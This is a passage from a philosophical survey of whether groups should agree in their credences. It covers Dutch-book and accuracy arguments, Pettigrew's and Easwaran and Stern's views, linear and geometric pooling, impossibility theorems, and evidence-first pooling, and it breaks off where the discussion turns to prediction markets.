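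Darrell Rowbottom defends Gillies by appealing to what couples do. In a passage that Easwaran and Stern quote, he finds it hard to believe that Christensen would call it rational for a husband and wife to keep making such bets, losing joint money every time, when they could easily talk to each other. He and his wife each consult the other before investing a significant sum from their joint account.

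Rowbottom's version differs from Christensen's in an important way: his couple keep losing. In Christensen's version, neither spouse knows that the other has been offered a bet, so it's hard to say what either should have done differently. Once Rowbottom's couple have lost a few dollars this way, each knows that the other is being offered bets too, and they need an excuse for not discussing them.

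Talking also doesn't have to change what either of them thinks about the weather. Rowbottom (2013), in *Group level interpretations of probability*, proposes that a group's degree of belief is a betting rate its members have agreed to use, which need not be a credence they all privately hold. The couple could agree to value rain tickets at 0.40 whenever they bet with joint money. He would still think 0.40 too high and she would still think it too low, but no bookie could be sure of profiting from them. This is a good deal of a concession to Christensen, who denied only that the couple's *beliefs* had to match.

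Members of a group still have a use for their private credences after the group agrees on a rate. Gillies and the economist Grazia Ietto-Gillies used intersubjective probability to interpret John Maynard Keynes's account of how investors form expectations. Zappia (2021), in *A Comment on Donald Gillies’s «Difficulties in the Logical Interpretation of Probability»*, replies that Keynes also wrote about professional investors who know how flimsy the market's conventional opinion is. These investors need their own probabilities to decide whether to bet against it.

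### Sharing a goal and being able to coordinate

Easwaran and Stern generalize Gillies's two conditions into a theory. They hold that people are under rational pressure to make their credences cohere when they share something of value and can coordinate their actions to promote it. This pressure applies only to the credences that matter to the shared goal.

They return to Christensen's shopping trip. While the couple stand in the car park, nothing they are doing together depends on whether it will rain, so they may disagree about it. A bookie could be waiting there, but couples don't usually need to plan for that. Inside the shop, they are buying tonight's dinner. One expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while the other expects rain and buys the ingredients for a roast. Each purchase is sensible given the buyer's own credence, but buying both is a mistake even if there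 is no bookie. The couple either waste money on a meal nobody will eat or have a dinner made of ingredients that don't go together. If they had talked, they might have bought pasta, which would do in any weather.

The actions of the congressmen Paul and Mitch are together sure to lose their party a point in the polls. Like the couple inside the shop, they want the same thing and can talk to each other. Easwaran and Stern compare them with two other people whose actions might combine with Paul's in the same way. Nancy belongs to the opposing party, so she has no reason to mind if Paul's party loses a point and may be delighted. Sheldon is a billionaire who runs a political action committee and wants Paul's party to win, but the law forbids him to coordinate strategy with Paul. The party can lose a point in all three cases, but only Paul and Mitch have failed to do something they should have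 done.

Easwaran and Stern think it is not enough for Paul and Mitch to agree on what each will do while leaving their credences alone, because neither knows in advance what choices he will face. To choose well when something unexpected comes up, both need to know how large a possible gain must be, compared with the possible loss, to make a gamble on the stock market worth taking. A credence gives them that ratio. If they agree to treat a rise and a fall as equally likely, they will turn down the two gambles that together lose the party a point, because each would expect to lose half a point. Easwaran and Stern call such shared numbers *institutional credences*, which are close to Rowbottom's agreed betting rates. But they doubt that we can sharply separate these from a person's real credences, since people already keep different beliefs for different parts of their lives.

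Their theory also applies to one person over time, and here they side partly with Christensen. Most people can remember what they thought yesterday and care about how things will go tomorrow, so they usually have good reason to update by the standard rule. That reason can lapse, for example when a lawyer has to argue in one trial that one man fired a fatal shot and in a later trial that another man did. It can also lapse for a religious convert, who may see his former self as more of a rival than a partner.

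It isn't always clear whether people could have coordinated. Easwaran and Stern consider someone who drank too much last night and can't remember what he learned. He could have drunk less, but this morning he can do nothing about it. Whether he was able to stay coherent depends on whether we consider only this morning or the whole period. The same ambiguity arises for groups. If a party never arranges for its congressmen to meet, each of them may have done all he could, though the party as a whole could have done better. Easwaran and Stern allow both readings and say that each gives a different conception of rationality.

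They also think the pressure to cohere comes in degrees. They live on different continents and can't always reach each other, so they may have more reason to agree during a call than between calls. They offer no formula for measuring how united a group is, so their theory is clear about couples at dinner and strangers at a racetrack but vague about most groups in between.

### What a group could be irrational about

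It's odd to call a group irrational if nobody in it is. In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew responds by generalising Easwaran's work on cities. Easwaran calls a city rational to the extent that its shared practices let its inhabitants live the different lives they are trying to live. For Pettigrew, a group may have an end, such as getting its members as much as possible of what they value, and it is irrational if it doesn't take the best available means to that end. A group of sworn enemies doesn't have that end, and a random selection of people from around the globe may have no end at all.

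This definition shows that Gillies's condition of a shared purpose isn't quite right. Pettigrew imagines people who come together to protect the wildlife in an area. If they care about nothing else, what is best for the group's purpose is also best for the members in total. But they may also care about their families, some of whom may be farmers who would suffer under the best conservation plan. The group's shared purpose can then conflict with its members' total good, and an argument from the members' total losses no longer shows what the group should do. A group can also have its members' total good as its end without any shared purpose, as some utilitarians would say of all sentient beings.

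We can't fault a group's members for failing to agree if they can't communicate and have no other way to agree. If they could communicate but don't, the argument for agreeing is also an argument for communicating, as long as that costs less than the loss it would prevent. Christensen's couple, for example, would be foolish to pay $2 for a phone call to avoid losing $1.

We could also describe everything in terms of individuals, without assuming that groups have ends. On this view, a group of sensible people does badly when its members don't think about how their choices will combine. Sometimes a member is at fault because she should have thought about it, but if she couldn't have known, nobody is at fault and the group was just unlucky. This view gives the same verdicts as Pettigrew's account in the cases so far, with the advantage that we can use it to work out who should do what next time.

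Hedden makes a more radical proposal in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, arguing that what a group should believe depends on the group's evidence and not on its members' beliefs. This avoids the impossibility theorems about combining members' judgments, because it doesn't combine them. If the husband has heard a forecast of showers and his wife has noticed dark clouds, the group's credence in rain should be whatever the forecast and the clouds support together, which might well be higher than either spouse's own credence. Their disagreement would then not be a fault in the group's opinion, though it could still cost them money if each bets on their own credence.

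### One bad series of bets among many

Pettigrew also has a more basic doubt about all these arguments, including those about a single person. A Dutch book is just one series of bets among the many that somebody might face. Credences that do badly against the bookie might do well enough in other decisions to be worth keeping. He argues in *Should we agree?* that to judge credences fairly, we should look at every decision they might have to guide and weight each by how likely it is to come up.

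Suppose, for example, that two people have credences 0.4 and 0.6 in rain, and each gets one chance to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone with credence *p* buys whenever the price is below *p*, which happens with probability *p*, and when she buys, she pays *p*/2 on average. Her average gain is therefore *p* × (1 − *p*/2) if it rains, and her average loss is *p* × *p*/2 if it stays dry.

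| Credence in rain | Average result if it rains | Average result if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.32 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | +0.42 | −0.18 |
| **Both together** | **+0.74** | **−0.26** |
| **Both at 0.5 instead** | **+0.75** | **−0.25** |

If both buyers move to 0.5, they do better by 0.01 on average, whether or not it rains, because the more hopeful buyer stops buying tickets priced between 0.5 and 0.6 and the more doubtful one starts buying tickets priced between 0.4 and 0.5. On average they own as many tickets as before but pay less for them.

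Pettigrew shows that the result is general. He relies on proofs by Schervish and the philosopher Ben Levinstein that, given natural assumptions about which decisions are likely, the average payoff from acting on a credence is a proper scoring rule, like Konek's measure of guidance. In this example, the average payoff falls short of the best possible by half the squared difference between the credence and the truth. Whenever a group violates Consensus, its members could adopt other credences that satisfy it and give a higher total payoff, averaged over decisions, in every possible world.

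This argument improves on the Dutch book because it doesn't require an ill-intentioned bookie, but it still depends on which decisions people are likely to face. If nobody offered either person a rain ticket priced between 0.4 and 0.6, moving to 0.5 wouldn't change what they did, which is Easwaran and Stern's point about the car park. Moving to 0.5 can also improve the average result while making a particular result worse. If the only ticket on offer costs 0.55 and it rains, the person who moved from 0.6 to 0.5 misses a gain of 0.45.

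Not every shared credence would help the pair. If both moved to 0.7, they would do better in the rain, but their average loss on a dry day would rise from 0.26 to 0.49. Only shared credences between about 0.49 and 0.51 are sure to improve their average result whether or not it rains. The argument therefore supports a particular kind of compromise, not agreement for its own sake.

### Agreement and accuracy

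A parallel argument applies to people who want to know the truth and don't care about money. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a way to measure how much a policy or practice adds to a group's knowledge. In *We ought to agree*, Kopec (2012) adapted this measure for groups whose members have credences, and found that any group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging their credences.

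The squared-difference penalty is usually called the *Brier score*. If it rains, a credence of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.36 and a credence of 0.6 gets 0.16, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the penalties swap and the total is the same. If both people move to 0.5, each gets 0.25 whatever the weather, and the total falls to 0.50. A smaller move, to credences of 0.45 and 0.55, would also lower the total, to 0.505.

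One of them is certain to become less accurate, though. The penalty rises by 0.09 for whoever was nearer the truth and falls by 0.11 for the other. Neither expects to benefit personally. The woman with credence 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she keeps it and 0.25 if she moves to 0.5. She does expect the move to reduce her colleague's penalty from 0.28 to 0.25. She would expect a still lower total, 0.48, if he moved to 0.4 and she stayed there. He would rather that she moved to 0.6. Kopec uses the averaging result to argue that what is rational for each member can conflict with what is rational for the group, and this example has that form.

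Kopec's proof had a gap, which Pettigrew points out in *Should we agree?*. It assumes that every proper measure of accuracy is convex, which for a penalty means that two people can never raise their total by moving to their average. The *spherical score* is proper but doesn't have this property. It awards points for accuracy, giving a credence *p*

*p*/√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) if the proposition is true, and (1 − *p*)/√(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) if it is false.

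Two people might have credences of 0 and 0.2 in a proposition. Adopting the average would lower their total score if the proposition is true, but a different shared credence would raise it whether the proposition is true or false.

| Credences | Total score if true | Total score if false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.243 | 1.970 |
| Both at the average, 0.1 | 0.221 | 1.988 |
| Both at 0.12 | 0.270 | 1.982 |

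Pettigrew proves that such an improvement always exists if the measure is continuous and proper and we add up the scores across propositions and people. His proof uses Bregman divergences, as the proof by Predd and colleagues does for one person. He also proves the converse, that a group which satisfies Consensus has no alternative that is certain to be more accurate.

The most doubtful assumption is that anyone should care about the total. Easwaran and Stern use an example based on the nineteenth-century "Bone Wars" between the palaeontologists Edward Cope and Othniel Marsh, in which Edward is 80% confident that the skull of *Elasmosaurus* belongs on the short end of its spine and Othniel is 80% confident that it belongs on the long end. Their total Brier penalty is 0.68 whoever is right, and it would be 0.50 if both were undecided. But each wants to be right and would be pleased to see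 the other wrong. By his own credence, Edward expects a penalty of 0.16 if he stays at 80% and 0.25 if he compromises at 50%, so he has no reason to compromise.

Some philosophers object that it never makes sense to trade one person's accuracy for another's. Easwaran and Stern answer that the accuracy argument for a single person already trades her accuracy about one proposition for her accuracy about another. If that trade is acceptable because both propositions belong to one inquiry, trades between people conducting one inquiry should be acceptable too. Their example is three scientists down the hall from one another who are trying to work out a molecule's structure.

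Even people who share an inquiry may have reason to keep disagreeing for a while. Philosophers of science have argued that a community is more likely to find the truth if its members pursue different theories. This reason also concerns accuracy, but the Brier totals measure only the accuracy of the group's current credences, not what it will learn later. Easwaran and Stern admit they don't know how to weigh current accuracy against later learning. Part of the conflict may go away if people can adopt an opinion as a temporary supposition while they work with others. The couple could shop as if rain had a 50% chance and go back to disagreeing afterwards.

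### When the members can't share what they learn

Averaging credences is also a poor substitute for communication. Easwaran and Stern imagine two mathematicians in 1965, Julia in Berkeley and Yuri in Leningrad, who are both interested in Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether an equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions. Julia is confident that if the Fibonacci numbers have a certain property, then there is no such method. Yuri is confident that they have the property. Suppose each is 90% confident of their own claim but only 50% confident that no method exists. Averaging their credences about Hilbert's problem would leave both at 50%, but any probability function that matches the 90% credences must give at least 0.8 to there being no method. They therefore violate Consensus, and one letter between them would fix this. In the story, the Cold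 War stops them from writing, and Easwaran and Stern call the result a tragedy and not a failure of reason.

People in that position can still do better or worse. Pettigrew's example has two members, Ada and Baz, who have opinions about two tosses of a fair coin. Ada will see only the first toss and Baz only the second. A planner can tell them beforehand what credences to start with, but nobody can send messages afterwards. If they both start at 0.5 for each toss and learn from what they see, they are bound to end up disagreeing. They could keep agreeing by ignoring the evidence.

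By the Brier score, Ada and Baz would be making a mistake if they ignored the tosses they see. If both stay at 0.5 for both tosses, their four penalties of 0.25 add up to 1. If they learn, each becomes certain about one toss and stays at 0.5 on the other, so the total is 0.50 however the coins land. Some shared credences would do better. When both tosses land heads, for instance, the total would be only 0.25 if Ada and Baz both had credence 0.75 in heads for each toss. But Ada can't choose 0.75 for the second toss only when Baz has seen heads, because she doesn't know what he saw.

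Pettigrew concludes that people who can coordinate beforehand but not afterwards should start with the same credences and plan to update them by the standard rule. If they don't, another available combination of starting credences and plans would be more accurate in total in every possible world. The proof builds on his and R. A. Briggs's proof for a single person, which Michael Nielsen later corrected and improved. Christensen and his wife could have followed this advice, noticed different things on the way to the shop, and arrived with credences of 0.25 and 0.5 in rain without either having made a mistake.

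## Can a group protect itself by acting on a single pooled opinion?

A group can protect itself from Dutch books at any one time by pooling its members' credences into one coherent set and betting only at those prices. The members can still disagree privately, because the bookie no longer deals with them separately. Staying safe as the group learns is harder. The obvious rule, averaging the members' credences again whenever they learn something, doesn't keep the group safe, and every fix gives up something that seemed reasonable.

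### Medians and averages

The choice of pooling rule matters even before anyone learns anything new. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and each of three members favours a different horse.

| | First horse | Second horse | Third horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second member | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third member | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Median** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.1** |
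| **Average** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

The median has some appeal as a pooling rule because, on a single proposition, it minimizes the total distance from the members' credences, and one extreme member can't move it far. But here a bookie can buy a ticket on every horse from the group for 0.30 altogether, and one of those tickets must pay 1, so the group loses 0.70 even though all three members are coherent. This can't happen with a single yes-or-no question and an odd number of members, because the member with the median credence in rain also has the median credence in no rain.

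*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the members' credences in each proposition, using the same weights throughout. If the members are coherent, so is the result. When there are at least three possible worlds, linear pooling is the only rule that guarantees this among those that apply one formula to every proposition and use only the members' credences in that proposition. McConway and Wagner proved this independently in the early 1980s, and Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) cite the result in *Groupthink*.

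Averaging the members' credences also leads the group to accept any bet that every member likes, if they all want the group to have as much money as possible. The bet's expected gain under the average credences is the average of the gains the members each expect.

### What goes wrong when the group learns

Suppose a group gives its two members equal weight. The first has credence 0.8 in *E* and conditional credence 0.9 in *A* given *E*. For the second, these credences are 0.2 and 0.1. Their credences in "*A* and *E*" are therefore 0.72 and 0.02, which average 0.37, while their credences in *E* average 0.5. The group's conditional credence in *A* given *E* is therefore 0.37/0.5 = 0.74. But if both members learn *E*, their credences in *A* become 0.9 and 0.1, so the group's new credence in *A* is 0.5.

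A bookie who knows the group's rule can use the kind of betting strategy that Lewis devised against individuals:

- now, he sells the group a ticket on *A* for 0.74, and agrees to cancel the sale and refund the price if *E* is false;
- now, he also sells it a side bet for 0.12 that pays 0.24 if *E* is true;
- later, if *E* is true, he buys the ticket on *A* back for 0.50.

The group thinks each price fair when the bookie offers it.

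| Bookie's profit | *E* is true | *E* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on *A* | 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24 | 0 |
| Side bet | 0.12 − 0.24 = −0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | **0.12** | **0.12** |

Without the side bet, he would make 0.24 if *E* were true and nothing if it were false. With it, he makes 0.12 either way. Neither member alone would be open to this exploitation, because each updates by the standard rule. *On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew 2016) credits Madansky with proving in 1964 that the gap disappears only if the two members agree about *E*, they agree about *A* given *E*, or one of them has all the weight.

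Russell and colleagues give an example in which every member likes the first bet. The board of Acme Corp has two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these probabilities. Everyone thinks the two results are independent. A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs give that a probability of 5/9, so the expected payout is about $20,560 and the board accepts.

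A year later the anvils fail. The stockbroker then offers, for $18,000, a bet that pays $37,000 if the balloons fail too. The directors' average credence that the balloons will fail is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens to the balloons. If the anvils had succeeded, she would have offered a matching bet on the balloons succeeding, with the same result. Her plan would work even if she told the board about it in advance, because the averaging rule would still commit the directors to both bets.

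The second bet was a bad one by the board's original average. That average gave probability 2/9 to both factories failing and 1/2 to the anvils failing, so the conditional credence in the balloons failing was 4/9. At 4/9, the second bet is worth only about $16,440. The board lost money because it discarded that credence and averaged again.

### Geometric pooling

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the members' credences instead of adding them, as linear pooling does. For each possible world, it takes the *n*th root of the product of the *n* members' credences. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that they add up to 1. For the two members who disagree about *A* and *E*, it works as follows.

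| | *A* and *E* | *E* but not *A* | Not *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Second member | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Square root of the product | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| **Geometric pool** | **0.1875** | **0.1875** | **0.625** |

The group's conditional credence in *A* given *E* is now 1/2. If the members learn *E* and pool again, they multiply 0.9 by 0.1 for *A* and 0.1 by 0.9 for not-*A*. The products are equal, so the group's new credence in *A* is also 1/2, and the bookie can't exploit a difference between the two credences.

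This works in general because learning *E* only removes the worlds where *E* is false. Each member scales up her credences in the remaining worlds by one common factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. The group's ratio between two worlds *v* and *w* depends only on those ratios:

*g*(*v*)/*g*(*w*) = [*c*₁(*v*)/*c*₁(*w*) × … × *c*ₙ(*v*)/*c*ₙ(*w*)]^(1/*n*).

Given *E*, the first member thinks *A* is nine times as likely as not-*A*, and the second thinks *A* is a ninth as likely as not-*A*. These ratios combine to 1 both before and after the members learn *E*.

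Geometric pooling would also have saved Acme. It assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of success and failure, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. At that probability the first bet is worth $18,500, so the board would have turned down the $20,000 bet even though every director wanted it.

The rule has other oddities. Any member can veto a world by giving it credence zero, and if the members together veto every world, the rule gives no answer. The result also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. In the table above, the group's credence in *E* is 0.375, but it would have been 0.5 if the members had listed only "*E*" and "not *E*", with one member giving them credences 0.8 and 0.2 and the other giving the reverse.

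### No rule has everything

A cleverer rule can't avoid all of these costs. Russell and colleagues prove that no pooling rule can do all four of the following:

- survive learning, so that pooling and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling;
- treat all members alike;
- treat all possible worlds alike;
- adopt any credence that all the members share.

Their proof needs only two people and three worlds. Suppose Ruth and Sam have these credences about a race between three horses.

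| | First horse | Second horse | Third horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Sam | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| **Pool** | **5/14** | **5/14** | **2/7** |
| Ruth, once the first horse has lost | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sam, once the first horse has lost | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Old pool, updated** | **0** | **5/9** | **4/9** |
| **New pool** | **0** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

Both members have credence 2/7 in the third horse, so the group must too. Their credences in the other two horses are mirror images, so a rule that treats all members alike and all worlds alike must split the remaining 5/7 equally. When they learn that the first horse has lost, their credences in the second and third become mirror images, and the same reasoning requires 1/2 for each. But updating the old pool gives 5/9 for the second horse and 4/9 for the third.

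For a group of two, the conflict remains even if the rule is allowed to treat some worlds differently from others. Also, if a rule sets the group's credence in a proposition using only the members' credences in that proposition, and it survives learning, then it copies one member.

Russell and colleagues examine two kinds of rule that survive learning and treat members alike. One is geometric pooling. The other is a *fixed prior*, in which the group chooses its starting credences once and updates them on whatever its members are certain of. This protects the group from Dutch books across time for the same reason that the standard rule protects a single person. But it ignores every opinion short of certainty. If all the directors became much more hopeful about anvils without being sure of anything new, the board's credence wouldn't move. The group's credence can also jump, because a member's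 credence in some outcome might sink from 0.1 to 0.001 with no effect, but if it then reached zero, the whole group would rule the outcome out.

Russell and colleagues prove that geometric averages, possibly with different weights for different members, are the only pooling rules that avoid such jumps, treat all worlds alike, and give the same result whether members pool their opinions before or after learning something. They also suggest a hybrid that includes the fixed prior in the geometric average as if it were another member's opinion.

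### Letting the weights change

Pettigrew prefers to keep averaging and let the weights change. He argues that a group can't sensibly put forward an opinion that all its members expect to be less accurate than some other. Suppose three climate scientists have credences 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 that the sea will rise by more than 20 centimetres between 2016 and 2030, and somebody reports their group credence as 0.1. By the Brier score, all three expect 0.2 to be more accurate than 0.1. Pettigrew shows, for any continuous proper measure of accuracy, that whenever a group's credences are not a weighted average of its members', there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. He also shows that members never all expect the same alternative to be more accurate than a weighted average of their credences.

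To survive learning, the group must give more weight to members who expected what it has learned. If the first of two members has weight *w* before they learn *E*, her new weight should be

*w*′ = *w* × *c*₁(*E*) / [*w* × *c*₁(*E*) + (1 − *w*) × *c*₂(*E*)].

In the earlier example, the weights start equal and the members' credences in *E* are 0.8 and 0.2, so their new weights are also 0.8 and 0.2. The new average for *A* is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is what the old average implied, and the bookie no longer profits. At Acme, if the anvils failed, the pro-balloon bloc's weight would become 2/3. The board would then have credence 4/9 in the balloons failing and would refuse the second bet.

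The impossibility results don't rule this out, because they concern rules that use only the members' present credences. Pettigrew's group also needs a record of its weights. Two groups whose members now have the same credences may act on different averages because their members made different predictions in the past.

Julia Staffel objects that the weights can change far too quickly. In her example, two polling experts, Nate and Ann, have been equally accurate throughout their careers and start with equal weights. Ann has credence 0.8 in some result, Nate has 0.2, and the result occurs. Their weights become 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Nate. If Ann then has credence 0.9 in a different result and Nate has 0.1, the group's credence is 0.74, so one bad call has taken away most of Nate's influence.

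Pettigrew admits that this is counterintuitive but gives two replies. First, Nate can recover just as fast, since a single prediction with their credences reversed would restore equal weights. Second, Pettigrew compares the case to that of someone who knows that a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%. After seeing 500 heads and 500 tails, she thinks the two chances equally likely, but one more head should give her credence 0.8 that the chance is 80%.

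The comparison is weaker than it looks because the example stipulates that one of the two hypotheses about the coin is true. Without that stipulation, anyone who saw 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would begin to suspect a fair coin, since a coin with either of those biases would almost never give that result. Nothing guarantees that either Nate or Ann is right about everything, and a long record of equal success suggests that both know something. Pettigrew's rule keeps the group safe from the bookie, but this doesn't make its weights a good measure of expertise.

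His treatment of independence is more convincing. Every Acme director thinks the two factories' results are independent, but they aren't independent under the average of the directors' probabilities. The average gives each factory a 1/2 chance of success, so independence would require a 1/4 chance that both succeed, but the average gives 2/9. Elkin and Wheeler argued in 2016 that such a group is open to a Dutch book. They think the group should also accept 1/4 as a fair price for a ticket on both successes, because its members agree on independence. A bookie could then buy the ticket from the group at 2/9 and sell it back at 1/4.

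Pettigrew replies that the group has no reason to accept the second price. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Its tosses don't affect one another, but after one head your credence in a second should rise from 0.5 to 0.82, because the coin probably favours heads. Likewise, the anvils' success is evidence about which bloc the board should trust.

### Pooling evidence

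Averages can also miss what a group's members collectively know. In another of Pettigrew's examples, two historians work in different archives. A pair of documents, one in each archive, would prove a controversial theory. Each historian has found one document but thinks it unlikely that the other has been found. Both therefore have a low credence in the theory, and their average is low too, although together they hold the proof. Pettigrew wants averaging to summarize the members' opinions rather than what they know. To summarize what they know, he would have them share their opinions and update before averaging.

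In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) propose pooling the evidence directly, which gives a definite way to apply Hedden's idea that a group should believe what its evidence supports. Their *evidence-first* method starts from the fact that equal credences can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Ahmed has seen a coin land heads in 30 of 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen it land heads in 3 of 10. Both have credence 0.3 in heads on the next toss. If they saw different tosses, together they have seen 33 heads in 110, so the group's credence is also 0.3.

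The difference appears when they learn more. Suppose both watch ten further tosses, all heads. Ahmed has now seen 40 heads in 110 tosses and Beatrice 13 in 20, so their credences are about 0.36 and 0.65, which average 0.51. The combined evidence, 43 heads in 120 tosses, supports a credence of only about 0.36. The simple average is higher because it gives Beatrice's ten earlier tosses as much influence as Ahmed's hundred.

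The method also has to avoid counting shared evidence twice. Suppose two people start with the same prior about the balls in an urn, equivalent to having seen one white ball and one blue. One then sees 4 white balls in 10 draws, and the other sees 7 in 10.

| | White, including prior | Blue, including prior | Credence that the next is white |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 7 | 0.42 |
| Second person | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
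| Group, if all the draws were different | 12 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Group, if both saw the same 4 white balls | 8 | 10 | 0.44 |

The two people have the same credences in either case, so any rule that uses only credences gives the same result in both. The group counts each ball once and the shared prior once. Babic and colleagues prove that the group reaches the same opinion whether it pools before or after updating, since either way it adds up the same balls. The method reduces to ordinary averaging when the prior counts for little and the members have seen almost nothing in common. Each member's weight is then proportional to how much that member has seen, whereas Pettigrew's weights depend on how well each member predicted.

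The evidence-first method can also give a group a different credence from the one all its members share, and in some cases that seems right. Suppose a company's heads of marketing, finance and operations each have credence 0.97 that it will break even, and each relies on different information. Together they have more reason for confidence than any one of them has alone, so the group's credence should be above 0.97.

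This method is in effect a fixed prior updated on everything the members have seen, so it protects the group from the bookie equally well. But the members must agree on a starting point, be able to describe their evidence, and know which parts overlap. People who could do all this could also share all their evidence and end up with the same credence. When the evidence isn't available, Babic and colleagues offer the method only as a standard for judging whether a proposed combination is reasonable.

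### Pooling incoherent members

If members are incoherent, an average of their credences may be too, as happened when Ruth repaired her credences and Sam didn't. The group can repair credences before or after pooling them. It can also repair and pool in one step, by choosing the coherent credences whose weighted average divergence from the members' credences is smallest. Pettigrew compares all three procedures using the influenza experts, Amira and Benito. With the same weights as before, 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito, the group's credence in a 2019 pandemic is as follows.

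| Pooling and repair | Repair first | Pool first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, least squares | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Geometric, normalising | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Linear, normalising | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.496 |
| Geometric, least squares | 0.458 | 0.496 | 0.460 |

The last column depends only on the divergence, so it has one value for least squares and another for the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind normalising. Pettigrew explains the agreement in the first two rows. He shows that among the additive Bregman divergences, which add up a separate divergence for each proposition, only squared distance makes all three procedures agree with linear pooling. Only the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes them agree with geometric pooling, provided the group measures from the coherent credences to the members' own.

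He thinks the procedures ought to agree because otherwise the group must choose between them without a good reason, and a decision may depend on the choice. The group could also lose money. Each number in the table belongs to a coherent set of credences, so a group that always follows one procedure is safe at any one time. But if a committee that uses linear pooling and normalising sometimes repairs first and sometimes pools first, a bookie can buy a pandemic ticket from it for 0.444 on one occasion and sell it back for 0.483 on another.

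Pettigrew considers whether the cause of the incoherence might determine which step should come first. If Amira had thought about each proposition separately and never noticed they were connected, perhaps the group should keep them separate for as long as possible by pooling first. He is unpersuaded, because keeping them separate caused the incoherence.

For linear pooling, the agreement also extends to overlapping propositions. Two further experts, Carmen and Donal, have credences in the next pandemic coming in 2019, in 2020, or in neither year. Carmen's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and Donal's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both are coherent, so their credences in "2019 or 2020" are 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, averaging gives 0.7 for "2019 or 2020" whether the group averages those two credences directly or adds up its averages for the two years. Geometric pooling over the three basic possibilities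 gives 0.743. Minimising the total Kullback–Leibler divergence over all four propositions gives 0.728, because including "2019 or 2020" counts part of the same disagreement twice. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to prefer averaging and least squares. A defender of geometric pooling could insist on the three basic possibilities, but would then need a reason for dividing the possibilities that way.

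### When members also want different things

So far the members have all had the same values. If they differ in both beliefs and values, there is generally no coherent compromise that respects every preference they share.

Suppose a couple are planning an evening out. He values boxing at 1 and ballet at 0, and she values them the other way round. Both value the cinema at 0.6. He has credence 0.8 in rain and she has 0.2. One plan is to go to boxing if it rains and ballet if it doesn't. Each expects 0.8 from this plan, so both prefer it to the cinema. But if they act on the averages of their credences and values, rain has probability 0.5 and boxing and ballet are each worth 0.5. The plan is then worth 0.5, so they choose the cinema.

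Other compromises fail in other cases. Suppose the couple can also choose between plans by lottery, and the compromise follows them whenever they agree, including when both are indifferent. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 then implies that the value of each plan must be a fixed weighted sum, *a* times his expected value plus *b* times hers. Consider four plans in which they stay at home unless the weather is as stated.

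| Plan | His expected value | Hers | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing if it rains | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8*a* |
| Boxing if it is dry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2*a* |
| Ballet if it rains | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2*b* |
| Ballet if it is dry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8*b* |

If the compromise is coherent and values boxing equally in any weather, the first two rows show that its credence in rain must be 0.8. The last two rows show that it must be 0.2. The compromise can meet both requirements only if *a* or *b* is zero, which means ignoring one partner completely. If the couple had the same values, the weighted sum would be the expected value calculated from their average credences, and this conflict wouldn't arise.

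Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a general result of this kind for two people in 1989, and the economist Philippe Mongin extended it to larger groups in 1995. The argument above assumes that the value of an evening out doesn't depend on the weather. But *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, the 1991 sequel to the 1989 paper, shows that even when values can depend on circumstances like the weather, a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

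But a group may not want to respect every unanimous preference. The couple agree on the plan only because each expects the weather to favour their own choice, and they can't both be right to be so confident. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group needs to follow its members' shared preferences only where they also agree about the relevant probabilities. Averaging both credences and values meets this weaker requirement. If the couple were choosing by tossing a coin they both thought fair, their compromise would never overrule a preference they shared.

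## Do real groups lose money this way, and what protects them without agreement?

Crowds of bettors do lose money to outsiders this way, but researchers can confirm only small losses. The best evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade tickets on elections, sport and other events. Polymarket, the largest of them, records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which account bought what and when.

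### Sure profits on Polymarket

On each question, Polymarket sells YES tickets, which pay $1 if the answer is yes, and NO tickets, which pay $1 if it is no. If one person will pay $0.60 for a YES ticket and another will pay $0.40 for a NO ticket, the exchange collects their combined $1 and later pays it to the winner. People who disagree about a single question therefore bet with each other, which leaves little profit for an outsider.

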